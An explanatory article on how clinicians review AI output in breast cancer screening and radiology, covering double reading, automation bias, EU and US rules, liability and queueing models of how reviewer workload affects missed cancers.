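# Reviewer capacity and the effectiveness of human oversight of medical AI

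## How clinicians review the output of medical AI

In human review of medical AI, a clinician examines an AI output, or the case behind it, before the output affects the patient. The output may be a mark on an image, a risk score, a place in a queue or a draft report. Radiology accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared as of early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine. Hospitals and screening programmes generally use such tools on the condition that a clinician checks the result and stays legally responsible for the decision. How well the check works depends on reviewer capacity, which covers the number of qualified reviewers, the time each has per case, and the attention and skill they bring to it.

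Breast cancer screening is a good example of how review works. Screening programmes examine very large numbers of women without symptoms, few of whom have cancer. Long before AI arrived, many programmes had written rules about who reads each image, who reads it again and who settles disagreements. Researchers have since tried AI at almost every step.

### One mammogram under double reading

The NHS Breast Screening Programme in England invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. A mammographer takes two images of each breast and notes any symptoms the woman mentions. The images then go to a mammography reader, who may be a radiologist, a breast clinician or a specially trained radiographer. Under the programme's guidance, *Breast screening* (updated in 2024), the reader should have the woman's earlier mammograms available and a room where they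 can work without interruption. The reader enters an opinion in the national database and gives a reason if the woman needs further tests.

A second reader then reads the same images. This double reading is mandatory in England and standard in many European programmes, while those in the United States typically use one reader. English services can hide the first reader's opinion from the second, although the paperwork sometimes reveals it. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader routinely sees the first reader's assessment (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

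If the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which a third reader or a small panel decides whether to recall the woman for more imaging, a clinical examination and, if indicated, a needle biopsy. Some English services also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, to limit unnecessary recalls. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German procedure, in which both readers hold a consensus conference with a head radiologist if either reader finds the case suspicious. Women in England should have their results within two weeks of the visit.

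Arbitration can prevent unnecessary recalls but can hardly increase the number of cancers detected, because a case that both readers pass as normal does not ordinarily reach an arbitrator. According to the English guidance, an arbitrator cannot raise sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that the readers flag) and can only improve specificity (the share of healthy cases that they leave unflagged). A cancer that both readers miss is found at the next screen or, if symptoms appear sooner, as an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. According to a companion document, *Breast screening reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers*, reviewing these women's earlier images helps readers recognise very subtle signs of malignancy.

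### Counting the errors

Sensitivity and specificity apply to software as they do to readers. A mammography AI system typically computes a score for each examination and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The table gives invented but plausible counts for 10,000 women, assuming a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 95% and a prevalence (the share of examined people who have the disease) of 1%. The systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports a prevalence of 0.71% to 1.22% for screening datasets that include interval cancers.

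| | Cancer present | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the examination | 90 | 495 (AI false alarms) | 585 |
| AI does not flag it | 10 (AI misses) | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Reviewers have to do very different work to catch the two kinds of error. All 495 false alarms are among the 585 flagged examinations, and where the software marks suspicious areas, it puts a box or a highlighted patch on each one. The reviewer looks at that spot and decides whether it is a tumour or something else, such as an old surgical scar. About one in six or seven flagged women has cancer, so a reviewer who works through the flags sees cancer fairly often.

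The ten missed cancers are among 9,415 examinations, about one in 940, and nothing in the AI output distinguishes the examinations with missed cancers from the rest. To find them, a reader has to search the whole of every image again for all 9,415 women, much as if the AI had never analysed the images.

The catch rate is the share of AI errors of a given type that the reviewer corrects. If a reviewer dismisses 396 of 495 false alarms and finds four of the ten cancers the AI missed, the catch rate is 80% for false alarms and 40% for misses. The pooled rate is 79% (400 of 505 errors), which looks good even though six cancers remain undetected. Catch rates also leave out the errors that reviewers introduce. A reviewer who dismissed every flag would correct all the false alarms but also discard 90 true detections, so any assessment of review also needs the sensitivity and specificity of the final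 decision.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion or the absence of one against the evidence in the case, lowers both catch rates. A reader may accept a mark on harmless tissue, or look less carefully at an image without marks. Some writers call the second habit automation complacency. Nina Kottler, a radiologist interviewed by Knowable Magazine, says that in both cases the AI changes the reader's level of suspicion without the reader noticing. Distrust causes the opposite error, leading a sceptical reader to dismiss correct flags.

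### Where AI enters the reading

The least intrusive way to add AI to mammogram reading is to display its marks while the clinician reads. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) calls this a concurrent overlay: the reader can consult heat maps and scores, but only the reader's opinion counts. The reader can correct false alarms immediately. Misses are harder to correct, since the reader has to keep searching unmarked tissue while marks elsewhere distract them. The Swedish MASAI trial, run by Lång and colleagues, addressed this partly by having readers look at the images before turning on the marks. The software offered marks only for examinations with the three highest of ten risk scores.

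Other designs hold the AI result back until a human has given an opinion. Eisemann and colleagues studied German software with such a "safety net". If the radiologist judges an examination unsuspicious but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspect region outlined, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the suggestion. In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, released the AI result later, only after double reading and arbitration had ended without a recall. In both designs, the AI can correct human misses, while its false alarms are left for humans to reject. An AI miss produces no alert and leaves the ordinary human reading unchanged. This protection is incomplete in the German system, which also puts a "normal" tag in the worklist, where the radiologist can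 see it before opening the images. A reader who knows that a safety net exists may also come to rely on it over time.

Replacing one of the two human readings with an AI result is a larger step. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on past examinations from two London centres. They kept the first reader's original opinion, took the second from a Google system, and had pairs of readers arbitrate under each centre's own rule. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall. The arbitrators saw boxes around suspicious areas but no scores. They could overrule an AI false alarm, but they saw a case the AI had missed only if the first reader flagged it, and the negative AI result might then weigh against the flag. If the first reader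 also missed it, nobody else looked at the images, as a second person would have done under ordinary double reading. The software could not process examinations of women with implants or those without exactly four images, so these would still need two human readers.

Warren and colleagues also compared the boxes with the true position of each cancer. The comparison matters because an AI system can correctly flag a woman who has cancer but mark the wrong spot. An arbitrator who then inspects the box, correctly judges the tissue there to be harmless and dismisses the flag misses the cancer.

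Small changes to the rule for combining AI and human readings alter which errors a human can catch. In one design that Sossavi and colleagues list, a positive result from either the AI or the radiologist leads straight to recall, so no reader can stop a false alarm before the woman returns to the clinic. A more cautious design lets the AI serve as second reader only when it agrees with the first reader, and sends every disagreement to a second human. De Vries and colleagues simulated a version of this design that accepts any agreement and a stricter one, "triage negatives", that accepts only agreement not to recall. In both versions, an image gets no further reading if the AI and the first reader agree not to recall.

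In triage, the AI score determines how much human reading an examination gets. In the MASAI trial, the software sorted examinations into ten risk levels of roughly equal size. Levels 1 to 9 went to one reader and level 10 to two, and readers could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, readers were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. When the AI misses a cancer by giving it a low score, a radiologist still reads the whole examination and can find the cancer, but reads alone and with the low score on the screen.

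Outside screening, radiologists usually produce a written report, which AI can draft for them to edit and sign. In *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026), a radiologist corrected factual errors in AI drafts, improved the wording and added clinically relevant detail. When a draft contains a false statement, the radiologist can check it against the images. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes to make that check easier with drafts that show where each passage came from, flag unsupported claims and stay editable until sign-off. Such links help much less when the draft omits a finding, because the radiologist has to notice it in the images without any sentence to prompt the search.

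Finally, the AI may act with no human review of the individual case. Some triage designs classify the lowest-scoring mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them, and some also recall the highest-scoring women automatically, so radiologists read only those in the middle. Clinicians can still correct an automatic recall at the follow-up clinic, but only after the woman has had the worry and the extra tests. When the AI automatically classifies a mammogram as normal, however, radiologists would have no chance to detect signs of cancer that it had missed, as Eisemann and colleagues, who modelled such a rule, point out. People would still supervise the system through its overall results, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls being "over the loop", but they would discover harm to individuals late. In screening, the harm would appear as an interval cancer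 (one diagnosed between screening rounds) or a cancer found at the next round. Rajpurkar and Topol, whose framework AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* summarises, nonetheless favour dividing cases so that AI handles some entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

### What review needs in order to work

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets four conditions for a person to oversee a system effectively. The person needs causal power, meaning they can take some action that would avert the harm; epistemic access, meaning they know when to act and what to do; self-control, which includes being able to keep their attention on the task; and fitting intentions, meaning they want to prevent the harm. Most radiologists' intentions are not in doubt. For a radiologist with a queue of mammograms, the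 other three conditions depend on time, skill, independence, authority and colleagues.

Reviewers need time most when checking for disease the AI missed. They can often judge one marked spot quickly, but searching for unmarked disease takes as long as a full reading. Reviewers develop skill by reading many cases and getting feedback on them. Readers in England must report at least 5,000 cases a year, including 4,000 screening cases, and the guidance expects them to study their own results and review interval cancers. To review AI output, they also need to know things such as when a particular tool tends to fail (for instance, when the patient moves during a scan).

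A reader's judgement is independent if they reach it from the images before the AI result can influence them. The most direct way to ensure this is to hide the result until they have made their judgement. Two readers who have both seen the same AI marks are less independent than two who have not, and may well make the same mistake, so double reading with shared AI output is not quite equivalent to the double reading that programmes used before.

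The reviewer must have the authority both to dismiss an AI flag and to recall a woman whom the AI has cleared. The review article *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) treats the power to override the AI as essential to clinical responsibility. Overriding the AI often creates work, because a disagreement can send the case to arbitration and require one or more additional readers.

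NHS guidance on *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS breast screening programme* requires services to keep readers within an acceptable workload, which the director of screening should formally agree. However, many countries are short of breast radiologists. A service without enough readers can let the queue grow, spend less time on each case or give some of the readings to software. Either of the last two makes it less likely that a human will find what the AI has missed.

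## What laws and product rules assume about the reviewer

The EU's AI Act and the US rules for imaging software both describe what the reviewer has to be able to do, but hospitals decide how many people do it and how fast. Neither sets a minimum time per case or a minimum number of readers, either of which could stop a short-staffed service from cutting its reading time.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

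The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI-enabled medical devices remain in this group after the 2026 amendments, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The Act splits the duties between the provider, usually the company that makes the system, and the deployer, in medicine typically a hospital or screening service.

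Article 14 deals mainly with the provider. Under the amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight has to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Hurrying through low-scoring mammograms, against the instructions, is arguably an example of such misuse. Providers must also enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the Act.

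| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for a mammography reader |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and detect anomalies | Notice that the software has begun to flag far more women than usual |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a low score can make a reader search less carefully |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that the top risk level may simply mean the highest-scoring tenth of examinations, most of them healthy |
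| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Recall a woman whom the AI rated as low risk |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Switch the software off after a faulty update |

These abilities are more useful against AI false alarms than against AI misses, because the reader can't tell from the output which low scores to override. Monitoring for anomalies does not help much either. The ten missed cancers in the earlier example were the number expected at 90% sensitivity, so a reader watching for malfunctions would have had nothing to notice.

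The provision on automation bias is also limited. The provider has to enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency, but awareness does not give a tired reader more time or better concentration. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine this provision and how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the problem between providers and deployers. The division matters because a hospital controls many of the conditions in which readers come to rely on software, such as session length and the number of cases in the queue. Experience may not protect readers either. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a mammography study in which experts were as susceptible as trainees when the AI wrongly downgraded a finding.

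Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as one way to help overseers understand the output. In imaging, these are often saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The same review cites a study of chest X-rays in which some of these methods located disease poorly, scoring between 0.024 and 0.16 on a measure where 1 is perfect. A reader who used such a map to check the AI could spend time on the wrong part of the lung.

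Article 14 only partly covers the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. It covers the power to act fairly well and knowledge of the system to some extent, but it hardly addresses the reader's ability to keep paying attention. It sets no time per case, no limit on cases per session and no staffing level for medicine.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers for one use of AI, which is identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. The drafters specified a headcount here because they thought the risk justified it, but they set none for cancer diagnosis. A screening programme that replaced one of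 its two readers with AI would not breach Article 14 for that reason alone.

### What the hospital has to provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A radiologist could reasonably argue that support includes enough time and enough colleagues. But the article gives no figure that an inspector could use to check a hospital's rota, and its third paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

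That wording allows a workload limit only indirectly, through the product's instructions for use. Deployers must follow these instructions, and Article 14 allows providers to identify oversight measures for deployers to put in place. A manufacturer could therefore instruct readers to search every image in full, or to read no more than a certain number an hour. It would have little commercial reason to do so, since hospitals often buy these products to save reading time, and a competitor could leave the limit out.

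Reviewer capacity also affects whether a hospital can carry out its other duties under Article 26. If the hospital, as deployer, has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Suspension is simple where the AI only marks images that two people read anyway. But if the AI has replaced the second reader, the hospital needs a person to do that reading for every examination from the day it switches the system off. A service that gave up its second-reader posts when it bought the software may have to choose between a growing backlog and single reading, whether it suspends the system under Article 26 or uses the "stop" button in Article 14.

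Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. In breast screening, six months would be too short to learn much about cancers the AI missed. Where women are screened every three years, a cancer can appear more than two years after a negative mammogram, and a reviewer would then want to know the AI's score for the earlier images.

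Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected staff and their representatives. Radiologists can bring up workload at that point, though the article requires the employer only to inform them.

### When the EU duties will apply

These duties do not yet bind medical devices. The Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028. The change follows the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Taylor Wessing attribute the delay to missing technical standards, guidance and arrangements for assessing products. The Act also has a grace period, so some older systems may escape the duties for longer.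 Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus clarifies the scope of this period.

The duties may never apply to medical AI in their present form. The Omnibus already allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where device law imposes equivalent ones. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025 to reform device law would move medical devices to another part of the Act's annex. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the devices would stay within the Act's scope but no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements. The Commission could still write specific rules for them later.

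National governments began to examine that proposal article by article in March 2026, according to the Council of the European Union. The European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law, and to have the Commission propose tailored rules for medical AI. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament was expected to vote in mid-December and then negotiate with the Council. Any later rules that result could also address reading time.

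### The US test of independent review

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that gives recommendations to health professionals from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendations when they diagnose or treat a patient. A program that suggests a drug dose might qualify if it shows the guideline and laboratory values behind the suggestion, because a doctor can then check the dose by following the same steps.

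Image-analysis software cannot use this exemption because Congress excluded any software intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image. The exclusion makes practical sense because a radiologist cannot retrace how an AI system computes a mammogram's risk score from patterns across a very large number of pixels. The radiologist can only read the mammogram and form a separate opinion. Independent review of an image therefore amounts to another full reading, which takes longer than the check in the dose example.

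Makers of imaging AI therefore generally need the FDA's permission to sell it, and the agency's classification rules describe the clinician's role. Software that detects and characterises findings is not meant to replace a clinician's complete review of the images, so a radiologist who looks only at the marked spots is not using it as the FDA intended. Software that sorts the queue may alert clinicians to an urgent scan, but it may not remove any scan from the queue, and the ordinary reading remains the default for every patient. The rules assume that the reader has time for the whole image but set no minimum time, and a signed report does not show how long the radiologist spent searching the image.

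Vendors sometimes describe a much smaller task than a complete review. Chad McClennan, the chief executive of Koios Medical, which sells AI for reading ultrasound scans, complained that doctors waste time and resources on thyroid growths that are mostly harmless. *Will AI replace doctors who read X-rays* (Perrone, 2024) reports his advice to let the machine look, then review and sign the report and "be done with it". This may be a sensible use of time if the software very rarely misses disease.

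In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them. Perrone's May 2024 statement that all FDA-cleared AI programs required a human in the loop was therefore too broad for medicine as a whole. After an FDA workshop on autonomous algorithms in 2020, professional bodies told the agency in a letter that it was too early to consider clearing them for radiology. In 2022 European regulators approved Oxipit's software, which reports on normal-looking chest X-rays by itself, and the company was applying to the FDA when Perrone wrote.

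### A rule that limits workload

US law does limit how much a reviewer may read in one field, cervical cytology. Laboratory workers search smear-test slides under a microscope for a few abnormal cells. As in mammography screening, most slides are normal and nobody notices a missed abnormality on the day. Federal rules cap the number of slides one person may examine in a day and lower the cap in proportion for shorter shifts. Within the cap, a supervisor must set a limit for each worker, based on the worker's performance, and reassess it regularly. The laboratory must also recheck a sample of the slides that workers called normal.

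A cap of this kind works as a minimum average time per slide. A worker who examines the maximum of *N* slides, spread over a whole shift of *h* hours, has 60*h*/*N* minutes for each. The re-examined sample gives the supervisor some evidence of whether that is enough time for that worker. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the FDA's rules for imaging software contain a comparable mechanism, but a hospital could voluntarily have a second radiologist read a random sample of the cases that both the AI and the first reader had passed as normal.

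Counting slides toward a daily limit is harder when a machine examines them first, typically selecting areas for the worker to inspect. If a slide counted as half when the worker looked only at those areas, the same limit would allow twice as many patients a day, with half the average time for each. Whether this is safe depends on whether the selected areas take half as long to examine and how often they leave out the abnormal cells. If the worker also searches the rest of the slide, it should count as at least one. A workload limit for AI-assisted mammography would have the same problem, because a quick look at a marked spot takes less work than a full search of the image.

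The English breast screening rules described earlier set a minimum number of cases per reader per year but no maximum. The guidance on remote reading leaves each service to judge what workload is acceptable.

### What liability encourages reviewers to do

Fear of a lawsuit gives radiologists a reason to check carefully even where no regulation sets the reading time. Bernstein and colleagues (2026) studied how the order of reading might affect a trial. According to a summary by EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*, mock jurors considered an invented case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist who read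 it only once.

The difference is large but relative. A rise from 20% to 30% of jurors would count as a 50% increase, and so would a rise from 50% to 75%. Mock jurors responding to a short hypothetical case may also judge differently from a real jury that has heard several days of expert testimony. Because the AI had flagged the scan, the result is most informative about how jurors would treat radiologists who dismiss a correct warning, and less informative about how they would treat radiologists who agree with an AI system that also missed the bleed.

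If the result does carry over to real courts, a cautious radiologist should read first without the AI and then look again with it. This order would also help keep the first judgement independent, so there are both legal and clinical reasons to use it. But the radiologist then has to read every image in full before seeing the AI result, which removes most of the time saving a hospital might have hoped for, and the second look adds to the work. Perrone wrote in 2024 that radiologists would probably go on double-checking every AI result for fear of being held responsible, which would wipe out many of the promised reductions in workload. In a 2024 survey that *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites, 47.2% of respondents expected their total reporting workload to rise with AI, and 43.7% named legal issues as a barrier to using it.

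Liability may also make reviewers worse at correcting false alarms. A radiologist who dismisses an AI flag may leave a record that the software gave a warning. In the example of 10,000 women, a careful reader would have to do this 495 times, knowing that any dismissal could later prove wrong. Recalling the woman is legally safer for the reader, since an unnecessary recall is much less likely than a missed cancer to lead to a large claim. But the woman then undergoes tests she did not need.

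Some hospitals ask reviewers to explain why they dismiss an AI tool's findings. Azeem Alam, a specialist registrar in radiology at Imperial College London, described an example in a panel discussion reported by EMJ. He said that a tool for finding lung nodules on CT scans may detect one true nodule along with nine false ones, and that his clinical director wants radiologists to explain why each of the nine is false. Alam said that he and his colleagues end up ignoring such tools altogether. This is one person's account, but it shows how a requirement meant to make review more thorough can lead busy reviewers to ignore the tool, including its correct findings.

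The panel agreed that the responsible radiologist is ultimately liable for an error. Alam objected that assigning liability often ignores the system and workflow problems that led to the mistake. Radiologists seldom control how long the queue is or how many colleagues are on shift. Even if a hospital sets a pace that leaves no time to read each scan before and after the AI result, the radiologist still signs the report and carries the legal risk.

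## How reading time and missed errors add up: a calculation

A hospital that sets a faster reading pace saves hours but accepts a higher risk that nobody will find a cancer. Four numbers give a first estimate of that risk: the number of people screened (*N*), the prevalence (*p*), the AI's sensitivity (*S*) and the reviewer's catch rate for AI misses (*c*). Of the *N* people, *N* × *p* have cancer. The AI misses a share 1 − *S* of those cancers, and the reviewer fails to find a share 1 − *c* of the ones the AI missed. The number of cancers that both miss is therefore:

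*N* × *p* × (1 − *S*) × (1 − *c*)

A screening service can usually estimate the first three numbers from its own records and from studies of the software. The catch rate is harder to estimate, because someone has to find out which cancers the AI missed and how many of those the reviewer found. Using the reader's ordinary sensitivity instead is likely to make review look safer than it is.

### Why the catch rate differs from the reader's sensitivity

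Readers and AI probably don't fail independently, because some tumours are hard for anyone to see, for example when dense tissue hides them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), citing a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, reports that lesions radiologists find difficult in screening mammograms are also difficult for AI. A reader who finds 80% of all cancers would therefore probably find less than 80% of those the AI missed.

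*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) expresses this overlap as a covariance. When the software and the reader search separately, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen cancer is the software's average miss rate times the reader's, plus the covariance between the two across cancers. The covariance is zero if the cancers that are hard for one are no harder than average for the other, and positive if the same cancers are hard for both. It would be negative if the software were especially good at finding the tumours that people overlook, and such software could be very useful even if it did much worse on most other cancers.

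Strigini and colleagues illustrate the problem with figures that are invented but of a realistic size, for a reader who sees the software's marks.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers in routine screening | 90% | 10% |
| AI misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses, when the AI has also missed | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses, when the AI has marked the cancer | 14% | 40% |

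Out of 1,000 cancers, this AI would miss 104, of which 63 are easy and 41 difficult. The reader would find about 52 of the easy ones but only 4 of the difficult ones, which is 54% of the 104. The same reader's sensitivity over all 1,000 cancers is 81%. Applying that rate to the 104 would suggest that the AI and the reader both miss about 20 cancers, but they would both miss 48.

Seeing the AI's answer can also change how the reader examines an image. In the table, readers miss 90% of difficult cancers when the AI has missed them and 40% when it has marked them. Strigini and colleagues warn against attributing this whole gap to the missing marks, because the "difficult" group may itself contain easier cancers that both the reader and the AI tend to find and harder ones that both tend to miss. That mix would produce a gap even if the reader ignored the marks completely.

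To separate the two explanations, researchers need people to read the same cases with and without the AI. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms both ways. They warn that common assessment methods can overlook cases where a computer aid makes decisions worse. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes that hospitals compare the clinician's and the AI's errors on the same cases, and repeat the comparison after each software update. Reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require this comparison, so a hospital that buys a product may have no published value of *c* to use.

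### A worked example

Suppose that a programme screens 100,000 women, that 6 in every 1,000 have cancer and that the AI's sensitivity is 80%. The AI flags 480 of the 600 cancers and misses 120. One clinician then reads every examination, which takes 833 hours at 30 seconds each or 444 hours at 16 seconds each. The table compares two assumed catch rates.

| | Catch rate 71% | Catch rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
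| AI misses that the reader catches | 85 | 47 |
| Cancers that both miss | 35 | 73 |
| Hours per AI miss caught, at 30 seconds | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Hours per AI miss caught, at 16 seconds | 5.2 | 9.5 |

A programme whose readers take 30 seconds and catch 71% finds 38 more of the missed cancers than one whose readers take 16 seconds and catch 39%. It takes 389 more hours, or about ten hours for each additional cancer. But the example doesn't show that the longer reading causes the higher catch rate. If the quicker readers also caught 71%, the extra 389 hours would find no additional cancers.

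The hours in the table slightly overstate the time spent looking for AI misses, because they include time spent on examinations that the AI flagged. With a specificity of 95%, flagged examinations would make up about 5% of the total. How long a reading takes is a larger uncertainty. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, double-reading an examination took 21 seconds on average without AI and 13 seconds with it, whereas an earlier study had reported 63 and 72 seconds. The shorter times covered only the period from when the images appeared to when readers decided whether to flag them, and the readers had no earlier mammograms to compare. At 63 seconds per examination, the programme in the example would need 1,750 hours.

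The number of women cancels out of the cost per cancer. If each examination takes *t* seconds, the cost in hours is:

*t* / (3,600 × *p* × (1 − *S*) × *c*)

Halving the number of cancers the AI misses therefore doubles the reading time needed to catch each one. With 30-second readings and a catch rate of 71%, that time rises from 9.8 hours at a sensitivity of 80% to about 20 hours at 90%, 39 hours at 95% and 98 hours at 98%. Readers still look at 100,000 examinations but find fewer missed cancers as sensitivity rises, so managers have more reason to shorten the reading or drop it.

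The catch rate may also fall as the AI improves. Suppose an update to the software in Strigini and colleagues' example cuts its misses of easy cancers to a tenth and leaves its misses of difficult ones unchanged. Out of 1,000 cancers, the AI now misses 47 instead of 104, and 41 of the 47 are difficult. A reader who behaves exactly as before catches 9 of the missed cancers instead of 56. The catch rate drops from 54% to 20%, and each catch takes about six times as much reading time.

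Strigini and colleagues calculated that this improvement would hardly affect patients. The reader would finally miss 18.7% of all cancers instead of 18.9%, partly because readers in the example pass over 14% of easy cancers even when they are marked. The same tenfold improvement on difficult cancers would lower the share missed to 17.1%, although only a tenth of all cancers are difficult. A buyer who compares products by average sensitivity would not see this difference.

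### When there is more work than reading time

So far in this example, the programme has had all the reading hours it needs. Whether a programme has enough hours depends on its utilisation, the amount of arriving work divided by the available reading time. If the readers in the example have 926 hours a year for 833 hours of work, utilisation is 0.9. If they have only 750 hours, it is 1.11 and they cannot keep up.

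Unless it finds more readers, a programme with 750 hours of reading time can let the backlog grow by 10,000 examinations a year, shorten the average reading from 30 seconds to 27, or have clinicians read only 90,000 examinations and leave the other 10,000 to the AI alone.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that uses the last option. If λ cases arrive each hour, a share *r* goes to review, and each of *k* reviewers can complete μ cases an hour, the queue keeps growing unless λ*r*/(*k*μ) is below 1. When reviewers are scarce, the system lowers *r* by allowing more errors in the cases it decides alone. Its statistical guarantee then holds only at this weaker standard, so the safety standard in effect depends on the number of staff.

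Waits grow long well before utilisation reaches 1, because scans arrive irregularly and some take longer to read than others. In the simplest queueing model, with one radiologist and random arrival and reading times, the average wait before a reading starts is:

mean reading time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

For CT scans that take ten minutes to read, the average wait is 40 minutes at a utilisation of 0.8 and 190 minutes at 0.95. A rise of less than a fifth in utilisation makes the wait nearly five times as long. The delay matters most for emergency scans. Waiting a few hours makes little difference to a woman who expects her screening result within two weeks.

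In *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024) studied software that moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue. Their example has one radiologist, ten-minute readings, disease in 10% of scans, and software with 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity. When the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, the software shortens the average wait for patients with the disease by about 36 minutes. (The paper also mentions a saving of about an hour in this case, but the average wait without the software is only 40 minutes.) In a quiet department, where scans hardly wait, it saves a few minutes at most.

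This kind of software does not add any reading time, so when flagged patients' scans are read sooner, other patients wait longer. By the standard formula for such a queue, flagged patients in the example wait about 2 minutes and unflagged patients about 49, compared with 40 for everyone without the software. The 5% of diseased patients whom the AI missed are in the slower group. A radiologist may still find their disease, but later than they would have without the AI. The catch-rate formula treats these late diagnoses as successes.

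The queueing model did reasonably well when Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared it with data from 11,252 CT scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs at one academic hospital. After the hospital introduced triage software, patients with a clot got their first report 22 minutes sooner on average during working hours; the model had predicted 30. On nights and weekends, when scans arrived less often, the difference was about 3 minutes, close to the predicted 2 and too small to distinguish from chance. The study compared periods before and after the software was introduced, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) extends the model to departments with several triage tools and estimates both the time saved and the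 delays for patients with other conditions.

These models treat the quality of reading as fixed. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) instead models reviewers who adapt to the queue. A reviewer glances at an AI output, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it only if that chance exceeds θ/(κ*K*). Here θ is the loss from the delay that an hour of checking causes to other work, κ measures how quickly checking finds errors, and *K* is the loss if an error escapes. A longer queue raises θ, so the reviewer lets more outputs through unchecked and spends less time on the rest. In one example, risky outputs become more common, the extra checking lengthens the queue, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so an output with a 20% chance of being wrong is no longer checked.

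The reviewers in this model skip checks because each check delays other work, not because they are tired or biased, so training them to resist automation bias would not remove the problem. The model is probably too optimistic about AI misses, because it relies on warning signs in the output, and there may be none for a mammogram with a missed cancer.

Bartolucci and Vivo also found that AI can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue. In their example, AI reduces the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but a few tasks take far longer because an error goes unnoticed and someone has to correct it later. At 0.6 tasks an hour, their formula gives an average wait of about 60 minutes with the AI and 50 without. At 0.9 tasks an hour, when the team is close to its limit, the AI shortens the wait from about five hours to three. In cancer screening, some of the extra work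 from a missed tumour would fall on other departments, possibly years later, so a screening service that measured only its own reading queue would not notice it.

### How to spend a fixed amount of reading time

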